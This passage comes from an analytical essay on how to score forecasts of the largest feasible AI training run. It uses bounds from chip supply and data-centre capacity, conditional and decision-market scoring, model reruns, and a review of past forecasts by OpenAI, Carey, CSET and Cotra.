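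Data on completed runs can't show whether such an assumption is right. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved this for animals exposed to several causes of death, where researchers observe only the cause that kills each animal first. The same observations are compatible with infinitely many relationships between the causes. In one example, an animal exposed to a single cause has a 37% chance of living to age 10. A researcher who wrongly assumes that the causes are independent could fit the observed deaths perfectly and still calculate that chance as 14% if the link between the causes is weak, or 0.2% if it is stronger.

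If the largest training run so far used 10^27.1 FLOP, the maximum could be 10^28, with labs using about an eighth of it, or 10^30, with labs using about an eight-hundredth. We can't determine which from a list of completed runs, however long it is.

### Bounding the maximum from both sides

The solution is to look for other evidence about the maximum. Medicine has a model for this too. If a patient tests negative for an infection at one clinic visit and positive at the next, the infection began at some time between the two visits. Statisticians call this interval censoring. If L is the lower bound and U the upper bound,

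interval score for a censored outcome = −log₂(P(U) − P(L)).

A forecast can be scored by the logarithm of the probability it placed between the bounds on the true limit. This differs from the interval score in the previous section, which grades a forecaster's range. Yanagisawa and Akiyama (2026) prove in *A Strictly Proper Scoring Rule and a Calibration Metric* that the logarithmic score is strictly proper under some common assumptions.

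In November 2026, the largest known site could do a 90-day run of about 9e27 FLOP, which gives a lower bound of 10^27.97 on the true limit. We use 10^28.7 as an illustrative upper bound. With these bounds, the three forecasts score as follows.

| Centre of forecast | Probability between the bounds | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| 10^29 | 0.25 | 1.97 |
| 10^30 | 0.005 | 7.75 |

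The ranking is now reversed. The forecast centred on 10^30 scores much worse because it gave the interval about a hundredth as much probability as the forecast centred on 10^28.

This method encourages honest forecasts only if the bounds give no hint of where between them the maximum lies. The scorer should be equally likely to arrive at a given pair of bounds whichever value between them is the true maximum. Clinic visits on a fixed schedule meet this condition. A scorer who lowered the upper bound whenever labs trained small models would violate it, because the labs' choices would then affect the score again.

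### Sites as a lower bound

An existing site can raise the lower bound without anyone doing a large training run. Here it raises the bound about sevenfold, from 10^27.1 to 10^27.97.

A site is weaker evidence than a completed run because the 9e27 figure is calculated by assuming a single job at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI warns that a developer might not use a whole data centre as one training cluster, even if all its servers are networked together. At 20% utilisation, the lower bound would fall to 10^27.67. The forecast centred on 10^28 would then have 0.66 of its probability between the bounds instead of 0.44, but the ranking would stay the same.

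Estimates of a site's capacity can also be wrong. For the record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects the true capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate 80% of the time, and the opening date to be within three months. A factor of 1.3 in either direction would put the lower bound between 10^27.86 and 10^28.08. The forecast centred on 10^28 would then score between 0.92 and 1.49 bits, which again wouldn't change the ranking.

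### Evidence for an upper bound

The firmest upper bound comes from the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and it assumes that chips enter service about three months after they are sold. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grew at the same rate, about 34 million H100-equivalents were in service at the start of November 2026. If one developer had used all of them for 90 days, the total would have been

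34 million × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8e6 seconds ≈ 2e29 FLOP,

or about 10^29.3.

No developer could have used every AI chip in the world, so a realistic bound is lower. At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute. A quarter of the November total is 8.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of about 5e28 FLOP, or 10^28.7. This is one way to get the illustrative upper bound. The bound is generous in one respect, because Google's chips are spread over many sites, and Epoch AI says that training across several campuses is uncommon and has been demonstrated only below frontier scale.

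The bound would be too low if a developer could have bought more chips. News from the supply chain suggests that this would have been difficult. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told a conference on 16 July that capacity for CoWoS, the company's advanced packaging process, was "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. CoWoS and TSMC's most advanced production lines were still in short supply late in the third quarter, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*.

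TSMC couldn't have fixed this quickly. Another article by the same reporter, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), puts the wait for new packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more. If TSMC had ordered more equipment in July 2026, it would have arrived in February 2027 at the earliest, too late for a run that started in November.

Memory was also scarce. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that high-bandwidth memory takes up about three times as much manufacturing capacity as ordinary memory, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

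Shortages like these limit the world's total supply, but not how buyers divide it. A rich enough developer could outbid its rivals or rent their chips. The total supply can also grow a little. SemiAnalysis calculates that switching a quarter of the smartphone chip production on one of TSMC's advanced lines to AI would free enough capacity for 1.5 million more of Google's TPUs. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the average for Broadcom's recent shipments, that is nearly 4 million H100-equivalents, or more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2.

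For later years, the scorer can start from forecasts of chip production, but these count chips of many different speeds. The research firm DIGITIMES expects companies to ship 26 million high-end AI accelerators in 2027, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. These would add 65 million H100-equivalents if the average chip matches 2.5 H100s, and 130 million if it matches 5. The scorer's guess about average chip speed would shift the upper bound considerably.

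Delays to large sites tighten the bound if the forecast covers only single-site runs. In June 2026, after reviewing the known sites that might set a new record, Epoch AI concluded that none would have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. For a 90-day run at one site, the upper and lower bounds would then be nearly the same, and most of the remaining uncertainty would be about Colossus 2.

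The most direct evidence would be a failed attempt. If a capable lab put 2 million H100-equivalents on one training run and couldn't keep them working together, few people would still believe a run of that size had been feasible. But labs have little reason to publicise such failures, and another team might have succeeded with the same chips.

### How the upper bound changes the winner

The choice of upper bound can determine which forecast scores best. The table shows how much probability each forecast places between 10^27.97 and several possible upper bounds.

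| Upper bound | What it assumes | Centred on 10^28 | Centred on 10^29 | Centred on 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28.7 | One developer has a quarter of the world's chips | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 10^29.0 | One project has half of them | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 10^29.3 | One project has all of them | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| None | No limit on supply | 0.52 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

If the upper bound is 10^28.7, the lowest forecast clearly scores best. If it is 10^29.0, the two lower forecasts are almost tied. The five American labs with the most compute could together reach roughly 10^29.0, since Epoch AI estimates that they used somewhat under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The ranking could therefore depend on whether "some developer" includes a group of labs pooling their chips. With no upper bound, the highest forecast again scores best.

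If a scorer sets a very high upper bound to be sure of including the true limit, this brings back part of the reward for exaggeration. But a bound that is too low penalises a forecaster who was right about a maximum above it.

If the evidence supports more than one upper bound, the scorer can calculate the score for each and take a weighted average. Suppose the scorer gives 70% weight to 10^28.7 and 30% to 10^29.3. The three forecasts then score 1.11, 1.53 and 6.51 bits, so the first still has the best score, but by a smaller margin than before.

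The weights must not come from the forecasts being scored. A forecaster who thinks the maximum is 10^30 will also find a high upper bound plausible, and shouldn't be able to improve their score by saying so. Jonkers and colleagues tested scores that filled in the missing information from each forecaster's own distribution. In three of their four simulated settings, a logarithmic score of this kind ranked a wrong forecast above the true distribution.

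### Who should set the bounds?

Few organisations know enough to set the bounds. Epoch AI is the obvious choice, and other forecasting projects already rely on its figures. In September 2025, for example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) whether anyone would train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. The question's background notes cite Epoch AI's estimates.

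Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that its records covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September they covered 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, so the missing ones are mostly smaller, but it concentrates on the United States and could have missed a large site elsewhere. That would make the lower bound too low and the score less informative, but the bound wouldn't exclude the true maximum. Missing chips are a more serious problem for the upper bound, because they could put the true maximum above it.

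Estimates for sites that don't exist yet are much less reliable. In December 2025, Lee reported that Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site was expected to have the capacity for over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. That would take roughly 4 million H100-equivalents. Six months later, Epoch AI's table listed 890,000 H100-equivalents for the site in February 2027 and no later expansion. A scorer should use sites that are already running for the lower bound and treat plans as weak evidence.

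Epoch AI also publishes feasibility forecasts, so it would be grading its own work if it set the bounds alone. Labs know their own capacity best, but they have a conflict of interest too, because they may want to look stronger or more restrained than they are. It would be better for someone other than the forecasters to set the bounds, using rules published before the forecasts are made. The rules would need to specify which chips count, how long the run can last and how much of the world's supply one developer could use.

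### Can anyone refute a feasibility claim?

A sceptic might object that feasibility claims are unfalsifiable, because the forecaster can always blame a small record on labs' choices.

Other people can score a forecast by checking its inputs, even if nobody attempts the run. Suppose a forecast says a 1e30 FLOP training run could start in November 2026. A 90-day run of that size would take about 160 million H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, and a nine-month run would take about 53 million. If only 34 million were in service that month, nobody could have started either run, so the forecast would be false.

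This answer doesn't help with values between the bounds. If the bounds are 9e27 and 5e28 FLOP, the evidence neither proves nor refutes a claim that 2e28 FLOP was feasible, so the objection is fair there for now. Later evidence may settle some of these cases. A lab might disclose how many chips it had, much as OpenAI disclosed its power capacity for 2023 to 2025, or describe a large job that failed. The scorer can then tighten the bounds and recalculate the scores.

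The inputs also depend on earlier choices. The Decoder reports that TSMC's capital spending didn't exceed its previous peak until 2025, although the rush to build AI data centres began in late 2022. More chips might have existed in 2026 if TSMC had expanded sooner. The shortage can refute a July 2026 forecast about November, because by July it was too late to expand packaging. But a 2022 forecast that a huge run would be feasible in 2026 if companies built the factories for it could still be right. The further ahead a forecast is, the more its upper bound depends on assumptions about what people will build.

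### How economists estimate a limit from output

Economists face a similar problem when they estimate how much a firm could produce from its workers and machines. They call this limit the production frontier, and they usually see only what firms actually produce. One method compares many firms with similar inputs and draws the frontier through the best performers. Another assumes that

log(output) = log(frontier) + noise − shortfall,

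where the shortfall is never negative. The economist chooses a shape for its distribution and uses the differences between firms to separate it from the noise.

These methods work best with many firms, some of which are trying to produce as much as they can. Only a handful of labs train frontier AI models, and most deliberately use their chips for other things. If every lab holds back, a frontier drawn through the best performer will be too low. The statistical method doesn't avoid this problem, because its estimate of the shortfall depends on an assumption about labs' behaviour that the data can't fully test.

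Comparing labs can still help estimate the lower bound. If a developer used the same share of Colossus 2 that xAI used of Colossus 1 in early 2025, its run would reach about 8e27 FLOP, or 10^27.9, slightly below the lower bound calculated from the site alone. An upper bound would have to come from evidence about chips, power and failed attempts.

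## How can a forecast be scored when its condition was not met?

Most feasibility forecasts are conditional. Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 depends on developers being willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI left a thorough analysis of such decisions out of its scope. If developers don't invest that much, a scorer has to decide whether and how to score the forecast.

### Cancelling the forecast

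The usual practice is to cancel the forecast. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a conditional question is "annulled" if its condition doesn't occur, and nobody gets a score. The questions come in pairs, one for if the condition occurs and one for if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains that only the forecast for the case that happened counts.

One conditional pair on Metaculus asked whether the 2024 US presidential election would have faithless electors, who break their pledge to vote for a particular candidate. The forecast was 51% if people considered the election fraudulent and 45% if they didn't. The condition resolved "no", and so did the question about electors. The 45% forecast received a Brier score of 0.20. The 51% forecast received no score because its condition was not met, so there is no way to tell how good it was.

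Cancelling is fair in that it doesn't penalize forecasters for a decision they never claimed to predict. But it leaves most conditional forecasts without a score. Someone who gives separate forecasts for five levels of spending will get a score for at most one of them. Cancelling also lets forecasters make extravagant claims with little risk of being scored on them. For example, a forecaster can say that 1e31 FLOP will be feasible by 2030 if governments spend $10 trillion, a condition that will almost certainly not be met.

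Conditions can also hold for a while and then fail. In the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, several teams projected the course of the epidemic under agreed scenarios. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* found that the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until new variants invalidated their assumptions. A forecast made in 2024 about 2030 needs its condition to hold for about 300 weeks. A scorer could grade such a forecast year by year for as long as spending stays near the assumed path, so that those years still count if spending later departs from it.

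Cancelling also leaves a biased sample of scored forecasts. Companies are more likely to spend heavily when chips are plentiful, which is also when large runs are most likely to be feasible. The table gives invented numbers for a developer deciding whether to spend $300 billion.

| Chip supply | Chance | Developer spends the money | Run is feasible for that money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50% | 60% | 90% |
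| Scarce | 50% | 20% | 40% |

The developer spends the money 40% of the time, and in those cases the run is feasible 77.5% of the time. If a government had decided to spend the money regardless of the chip supply, the chance that the run is feasible would be 65%. A planner worried about a determined government needs the 65% figure. But if the scorer cancels the forecast whenever the money isn't spent, saying 77.5% has an expected Brier score of 0.174 and saying 65% has one of 0.190. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who answers the planner's question does worse.

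### Splitting the forecast into three parts

Instead of cancelling, a scorer can ask forecasters to state how likely the condition is and grade that too. For a run of a given size to be built, it has to be feasible, someone has to attempt it, and the attempt has to succeed. The probability that it is built is therefore

P(built) = f × a × s,

where f is the probability that the run is feasible, a is the probability that someone attempts it if it is feasible, and s is the probability that such an attempt succeeds.

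The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the logarithmic score for a completed run splits in the same way:

−log₂ P(built) = −log₂ f − log₂ a − log₂ s.

Brier scores don't add up like this, which is a good reason to use the logarithmic score here.

Suppose Forecaster C states 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 for the three parts, and Forecaster D states 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. C thinks the run is very likely feasible but doubts that anyone will try it. D thinks the run is probably infeasible but that labs would very likely try it if they could. Both imply a probability of 0.243 that it gets built, so the headline figure doesn't show how their views differ. Metaculus gives a similar reason for offering conditional pairs, noting that two people can agree on every headline forecast and still have very different ideas of how the events are related.

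The table shows which parts a scorer can grade in each case, and the total score in bits.

| What happened | Parts with a score | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run built | All three | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Attempt failed, but the run was feasible | All three | 5.21 | 5.21 |
| Attempt failed because the run was not feasible | Feasibility | 3.32 | 0.51 |
| Nobody tried, but the run was feasible | Feasibility and attempt | 0.67 | 5.06 |
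| Nobody tried, and the run was not feasible | Feasibility | 3.32 | 0.51 |

If a lab builds the run, C and D have equal totals, but C scores 0.15 bits on feasibility and 1.74 on the attempt, while D's scores are reversed. This doesn't show that C is the better judge of feasibility. If a scorer grades feasibility only when someone builds the run, the answer is always "yes", which again rewards the highest forecast. The feasibility score is safe to use on its own only if the scorer also grades it when the answer is "no".

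Every row of the table except the first depends on someone finding out whether the run was feasible, either by investigating the failed attempt or by using bounds like those described in the previous section.

When there is no such evidence, the scorer can still grade the probability that each forecaster gave to what everyone saw. This requires a fourth number, the probability b that someone attempts the run even though it isn't feasible. The probability of a failed attempt is then

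f × a × (1 − s) + (1 − f) × b.

If both forecasters put b at 10%, C gave a failed attempt a probability of 3.7% and D gave it 9.7%, so a failure would put D, who doubted that the run was feasible, ahead by 1.4 bits. If nobody tries, C leads by only 0.13 bits, because C gave that outcome 72% and D gave it 66%.

If labs never attempt infeasible runs, b is zero and scoring cannot distinguish the two forecasters. Both give a probability of 24.3% to a completed run, 2.7% to a failed attempt and 73% to no attempt. Their total scores would stay equal over any number of such cases, even though they disagree completely about what is feasible. Splitting the forecast shows this disagreement, but resolving it requires evidence about feasibility.

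### When labs read the forecasts

So far, the forecasts have had no effect on what labs do. That may be wrong if labs read them before deciding.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed making decisions with conditional prediction markets. A company would open one market for each option, choose the option with the best forecast, and void the other markets. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this can reward forecasters for misleading the company. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.

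The market scores a forecast by how much it improves on the previous one. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert scores nothing because they had nothing to add to the wind forecast. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and the expert expects to gain 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

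Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a strictly proper score exists for such decisions if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If the decision maker will never choose a particular option, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same payment as each other for any given report. No scoring rule can then make each of them strictly prefer their own honest answer.

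If every option has some chance of being chosen, the solution is to divide each score by the probability that the decision maker would choose that option. For example, if an option has a one-in-ten chance, its score is multiplied by ten when the decision maker chooses it.

Suppose a lab will attempt a 1e28 FLOP run if a forecaster gives it at least a 40% chance of working, and a 3e27 FLOP run otherwise. The forecaster believes the larger run has a 50% chance of working and the smaller one 90%. The table shows the forecaster's expected Brier score for honestly reporting 50% for the larger run and for reporting 30% instead.

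| How the lab chooses and how the scorer scores | Says 50% | Says 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Lab always follows the forecast | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Lab follows it 90% of the time, ordinary scores | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Lab follows it 90% of the time, scores divided by probability | 0.34 | 0.38 |

In the first two rows, the forecaster gets a better score by talking the lab out of the larger run, because the smaller one is easier to predict. If the lab always follows the forecast, nobody will find out that the 30% was dishonest. Random choice doesn't fix this by itself, as the second row shows. An honest forecast gets the better score only when the scorer also divides by the probabilities.

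According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), the forecaster doesn't need to know the lottery's probabilities, only to trust that none of them is zero. But the lab would have to follow the lottery's result, and no lab will let a lottery decide how to spend billions of dollars. Hudson (2024) makes the same objection about decision makers in general in *Joint Scoring Rules*, because they often can't commit to choosing a sufficiently bad option at random. Making the lottery very unlikely to pick the worse option doesn't help much. If the probability is one in a thousand, the scorer has to multiply the score by a thousand, and Chen and colleagues show that the most the decision maker could have to pay grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

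Hudson's alternative is to make forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is their own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so they gain nothing by steering the lab towards an easy question, which would help the others just as much. The lab can then choose the option it likes best. However, the main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, while people who forecast training compute disagree about much more basic things.

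*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes estimating how hard each question was and subtracting that from the score. The method needs at least two outcomes for each option that comes up, but a lab decides on its largest run once.

The same paper gives a good reason to keep the "if" despite these problems. When a forecast affects what people do, an unconditional question may have no correct answer. If a trusted forecaster announces that nobody will attempt a run of 1e28 FLOP, a lab might attempt one to get ahead of its rivals. If the forecaster announces that someone will, the lab might not bother. The conditional question, whether the run would work if someone tried it, still has a correct answer as long as the forecast affects the result only through the decision to try.

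The danger depends on how much influence a forecaster has. A lab with its own engineers probably gives little weight to a public forecast, but it may rely heavily on its advisers and staff. If forecasters do have influence, the scorer could keep their forecasts sealed until the lab has decided, but then the lab couldn't use them to make its decision. A better option is to grade feasibility on evidence that will be available whatever the lab decides, such as how many chips it owns.

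### Rerunning the model with what actually happened

If an input to a forecaster's model, such as spending or power, differs from what the forecaster assumed, a scorer can rerun the model with the actual value to see what it would have predicted.

Climate scientists have the same problem when they judge temperature projections, which depend on both the model's physics and how much greenhouse gas people emit. RealClimate (2019) notes that emissions depend on how societies behave, so it makes sense to judge the physics separately.

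Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, did this for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared the projected warming with the warming that followed, from the year of publication until 2017 or the end of the projection. Then they compared how much warming there was for a given amount of forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences. The measure was

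3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing,

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. This isn't literally a rerun, because nobody ran the old models again. It is a shortcut that works if warming is roughly proportional to forcing.

A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% interval for the difference between them included zero. Of the 17 projections, 10 were consistent on temperature alone and 14 were consistent after the correction for forcing. The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 projection, whose middle scenario overestimated the warming by about 54%. But forcing in that scenario also grew 27% faster than it did in reality, and after correcting for this, the projection was consistent.

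The net gain of four consists of five projections that became consistent after the correction and one, published in 1970 by the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell, that became inconsistent. Mitchell's model had predicted the temperature very well, with a skill of 0.91 out of 1, but its skill fell to 0.41 when judged on the response to forcing. In his model, as in several others of its time, the atmosphere adjusted to forcing at once, without the delay caused by the oceans, which made the response too strong. The model also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak and cancelled out the first error.

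The average skill was 0.69 both before and after the correction, so it did not improve every model's score. This makes the exercise more convincing, because a method that could only improve scores would be a way of making excuses for wrong forecasts.

### The steps for a compute model

Suppose someone forecast in 2025 that a run of 1.2e29 FLOP would be feasible in 2028 if the largest developer spent $400 billion on computing, but the developer spent only $150 billion. These numbers are invented.

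| Input | Forecast | Actual | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $400 billion | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $20,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Share of chips in one run | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Utilisation | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Length of run | 180 days | 60 days | 180 days |
| Largest run (FLOP) | 1.2e29 | 1e27 | 4.7e28 |

The first step is to reproduce the original forecast. Dividing $400 billion by $20,000 gives 20 million H100-equivalents. If half of them work on one run for 180 days, or 15.6 million seconds, the total is

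10 million × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 15.6e6 seconds ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP.

The scorer next decides which inputs to replace. Spending was the condition, so the scorer puts in the actual $150 billion. The cost of a chip was part of what the forecaster claimed to know, so it stays at $20,000. The share of chips and the length of the run also stay, because they define what the forecaster meant by feasible. If the scorer replaced every input with its actual value, the result would be the developer's actual run, 1e27 FLOP, and any forecaster who multiplied correctly would get a perfect score.

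With only the spending changed, the model gives 7.5 million chips and a largest run of 4.7e28 FLOP.

The last step is to compare this with the best estimate of what the developer could have done. At the actual cost of $30,000 per chip, the developer owned 5 million chips. Half of those running for 180 days would have reached 3.1e28 FLOP, so the original forecast was too high by a factor of 4. A factor of 2.7 came from the spending, and the remaining 1.5 came from the forecaster's mistake about the cost of chips.

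The scorer can then apply an ordinary scoring rule. If the forecaster gave a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude, the CRPS is 0.49 for the original forecast and 0.10 for the rerun. If the evidence gives only upper and lower bounds on the feasible maximum, the scorer uses the interval-censored score instead of the CRPS.

### What a rerun can't separate

A rerun can reveal that a forecast was right by accident, as it did with Mitchell's. Suppose another forecaster used the same model but expected spending of $100 billion. At $20,000 a chip, the model would forecast 5 million chips, which is exactly right. With the actual spending of $150 billion, it gives 7.5 million, which is too high because the assumed cost per chip was too low.

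Rerunning the model can't reveal two errors inside it that cancel out. If the forecaster had estimated both chip cost and utilisation a third too low, the rerun would match the estimate exactly. Checking each input separately would expose both errors, but only if someone knows the true values.

A wrong model can also look right because of a lucky input. The rerun tests the model at $150 billion, not at the $400 billion in the forecast. Suppose that packaging plants could have supplied only 8 million H100-equivalents to this developer at any price. A model that ignored this limit might do very well at $150 billion, which buys 5 million, and still be badly wrong at $400 billion. A good score for the rerun therefore doesn't show that the original claim was accurate. Hausfather and colleagues had a similar problem with Hansen's lowest scenario, in which forcing hardly changed after 2000. That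 scenario failed their corrected test, although two others from the same model passed. They attribute the failure to the limits of their measure when the assumed forcing is very different from the real one.

The actual inputs may be uncertain. RealClimate points out that scientists still don't know the true forcing exactly, mainly because of aerosols, small airborne particles from human and natural sources. Spending on computing is no easier to measure, since companies report totals that include buildings, land and chips for customers. If the developer in the example had spent $100 billion on its own computing, not $150 billion, the rerun would give 3.1e28 FLOP, and the forecaster's error of 1.5 would seem to vanish. The scorer couldn't tell whether the model was wrong about chips or the spending figure was wrong.

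Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a condition and what is part of the claim. In the example, a forecaster could turn a miss by a factor of 1.5 into a perfect score by saying afterwards that chip prices had also been a condition. Publishing the conditions with the forecast prevents this. Reporting the original score next to the rerun's score shows how much of the improvement comes from those conditions.

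## How have past forecasts of feasible training compute fared?

Few people who have forecast the limits of training compute gave probabilities, and several of the most careful forecasts are for dates still to come. Most forecasts are single numbers, so the scores below measure how far each forecast missed, in orders of magnitude. A score of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten, and 0.3 means a factor of about two.

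### 2018: how long could anyone afford the trend?

In May 2018, OpenAI's "AI and Compute" reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough, but that forecast is too hedged to score.

Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, was more definite. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) reports that he told a House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years using only proven hardware. This was a practice forecast. The largest run at the time, for the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, took about 1.6e23 FLOP, so tenfold growth each year would have led to 1.6e28 FLOP by mid-2023. The largest known run by then was GPT-4's, at 2.1e25 FLOP, so the forecast was too high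 by 2.9 orders of magnitude.

Carey argued that the trend would become unaffordable after 3.5 to 10 years. Compute was growing tenfold a year, but its price was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. The time left was therefore

(1.1 to 1.4 years) × log₁₀(spending limit ÷ $10 million).

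| Who pays | Spending limit | Trend ends after |
|---|---|---|
| A large technology company | $20 billion | 3.7 to 4.6 years |
| The US government | $200 billion, or 1% of GDP | 4.9 to 6.0 years |
| The US government, with compute 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | 8.2 to 10.2 years |

This was a feasibility claim, but it had consequences for practice too, because if nobody can afford to stay on a trend, nobody will.

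The trend stopped sooner than that. According to the forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. GPT-3, the largest run in 2020, used 3.1e23 FLOP, not quite twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Returning to the trend would have required about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

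Carey's limit for a private company was at least 13 times higher than that, so the trend didn't end because companies had run out of money. The forecast still counts as correct, but so would a forecast that the trend could last at most 50 years, because only an unexpectedly large training run could have refuted either.

Carey based the $20 billion spending limit on the yearly research budgets of Amazon and Google. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. No known training run has cost close to $20 billion, but a company could now pay for one without the government's help.

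Training compute took longer than spending to reach the projected level. Under Carey's projection, a company that stayed on the trend until it reached the private limit would have done a 1.1e27 FLOP training run in early 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year with about a fiftieth as much compute. The first run of that size may have been Claude Mythos in 2026, if outside guesses are right.

### January 2022: would cost soon stop the growth?

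Lohn and Musser (2022), writing for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made the same argument from a later starting point. In *AI and Compute*, they predicted that the 3.4-month trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it hadn't already.

They priced the trend at Google's cloud rates. At constant prices, the largest run would cost $450 million at the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, and by June 2026 more than the GDP of the United States. Even if prices halved every two years, the cost would pass US GDP by May 2027. The supply of chips led to a similar limit. By the end of 2025, a model on the trend would need every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. If the estimate of the chip supply was ten times too low, the trend would reach that limit one year later.

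Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break. Had it continued, the largest run at the end of 2025 would have used about 1.5e30 FLOP, 3,000 times as much as Grok 4. They called it "almost certain" that developers could not keep up the old growth rate. If "almost certain" means 95%, their Brier score is 0.0025, nearly perfect. But the question was easy by the time they wrote, because GPT-3 was already 5.5 times below the trend when it came out in 2020, as they noted.

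They expected compute to keep growing after the break, but more slowly, and gave no rate, so this forecast can't be scored. They concluded that progress would depend more on better algorithms than on more compute, and advised policymakers to focus on talent instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power. Training compute for frontier language models has since grown about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, according to Epoch AI. That is about half the old rate, but Grok 4's training run still used 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3's did five years earlier.

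Two of the obstacles they described turned out to be weaker than they seemed:

- They thought that coordinating many processors was arguably the main barrier to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted it could go much further. Their example of a large job used 4,480 GPUs. In 2024, developers trained models on about 100,000 H100s.
- They found that the price of computation had hardly fallen since 2017. Since 2023, performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, which is faster than in their most optimistic case.

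Lohn and Musser also estimated GPT-4's training compute before the model existed. They assumed a model 100 times the size of GPT-3, with 17.5 trillion parameters, which would need at least 3.9e25 FLOP. The actual figure was about 2.1e25 FLOP, so their estimate was 0.27 orders of magnitude too high. GPT-4 is rumoured to have 1.8 trillion parameters. If so, they overestimated its size about tenfold, even though their compute estimate was close.

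### Cotra and the superforecasters

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast when someone could afford the compute to train a transformative AI model. To do this, she forecast the price of compute and how much developers would spend on the largest training run. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Either 31 or 32 of the superforecasters answered each relevant question.

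Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the two groups of forecasts. The last column adds what has happened since.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by end of 2024 | $170 million to $790 million |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 in 2025 | 7e17 in 2024 | 7e17 to 3.6e18 |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 7 to 12 months |
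| Time for the price to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |

We can score the first two rows now. The last two describe growth until 2050 or later, so a few fast years aren't enough to score them, but they greatly affect the result. The chance that enough compute is affordable by 2050 is about 46% with Cotra's inputs and about 20% with the superforecasters' median inputs.

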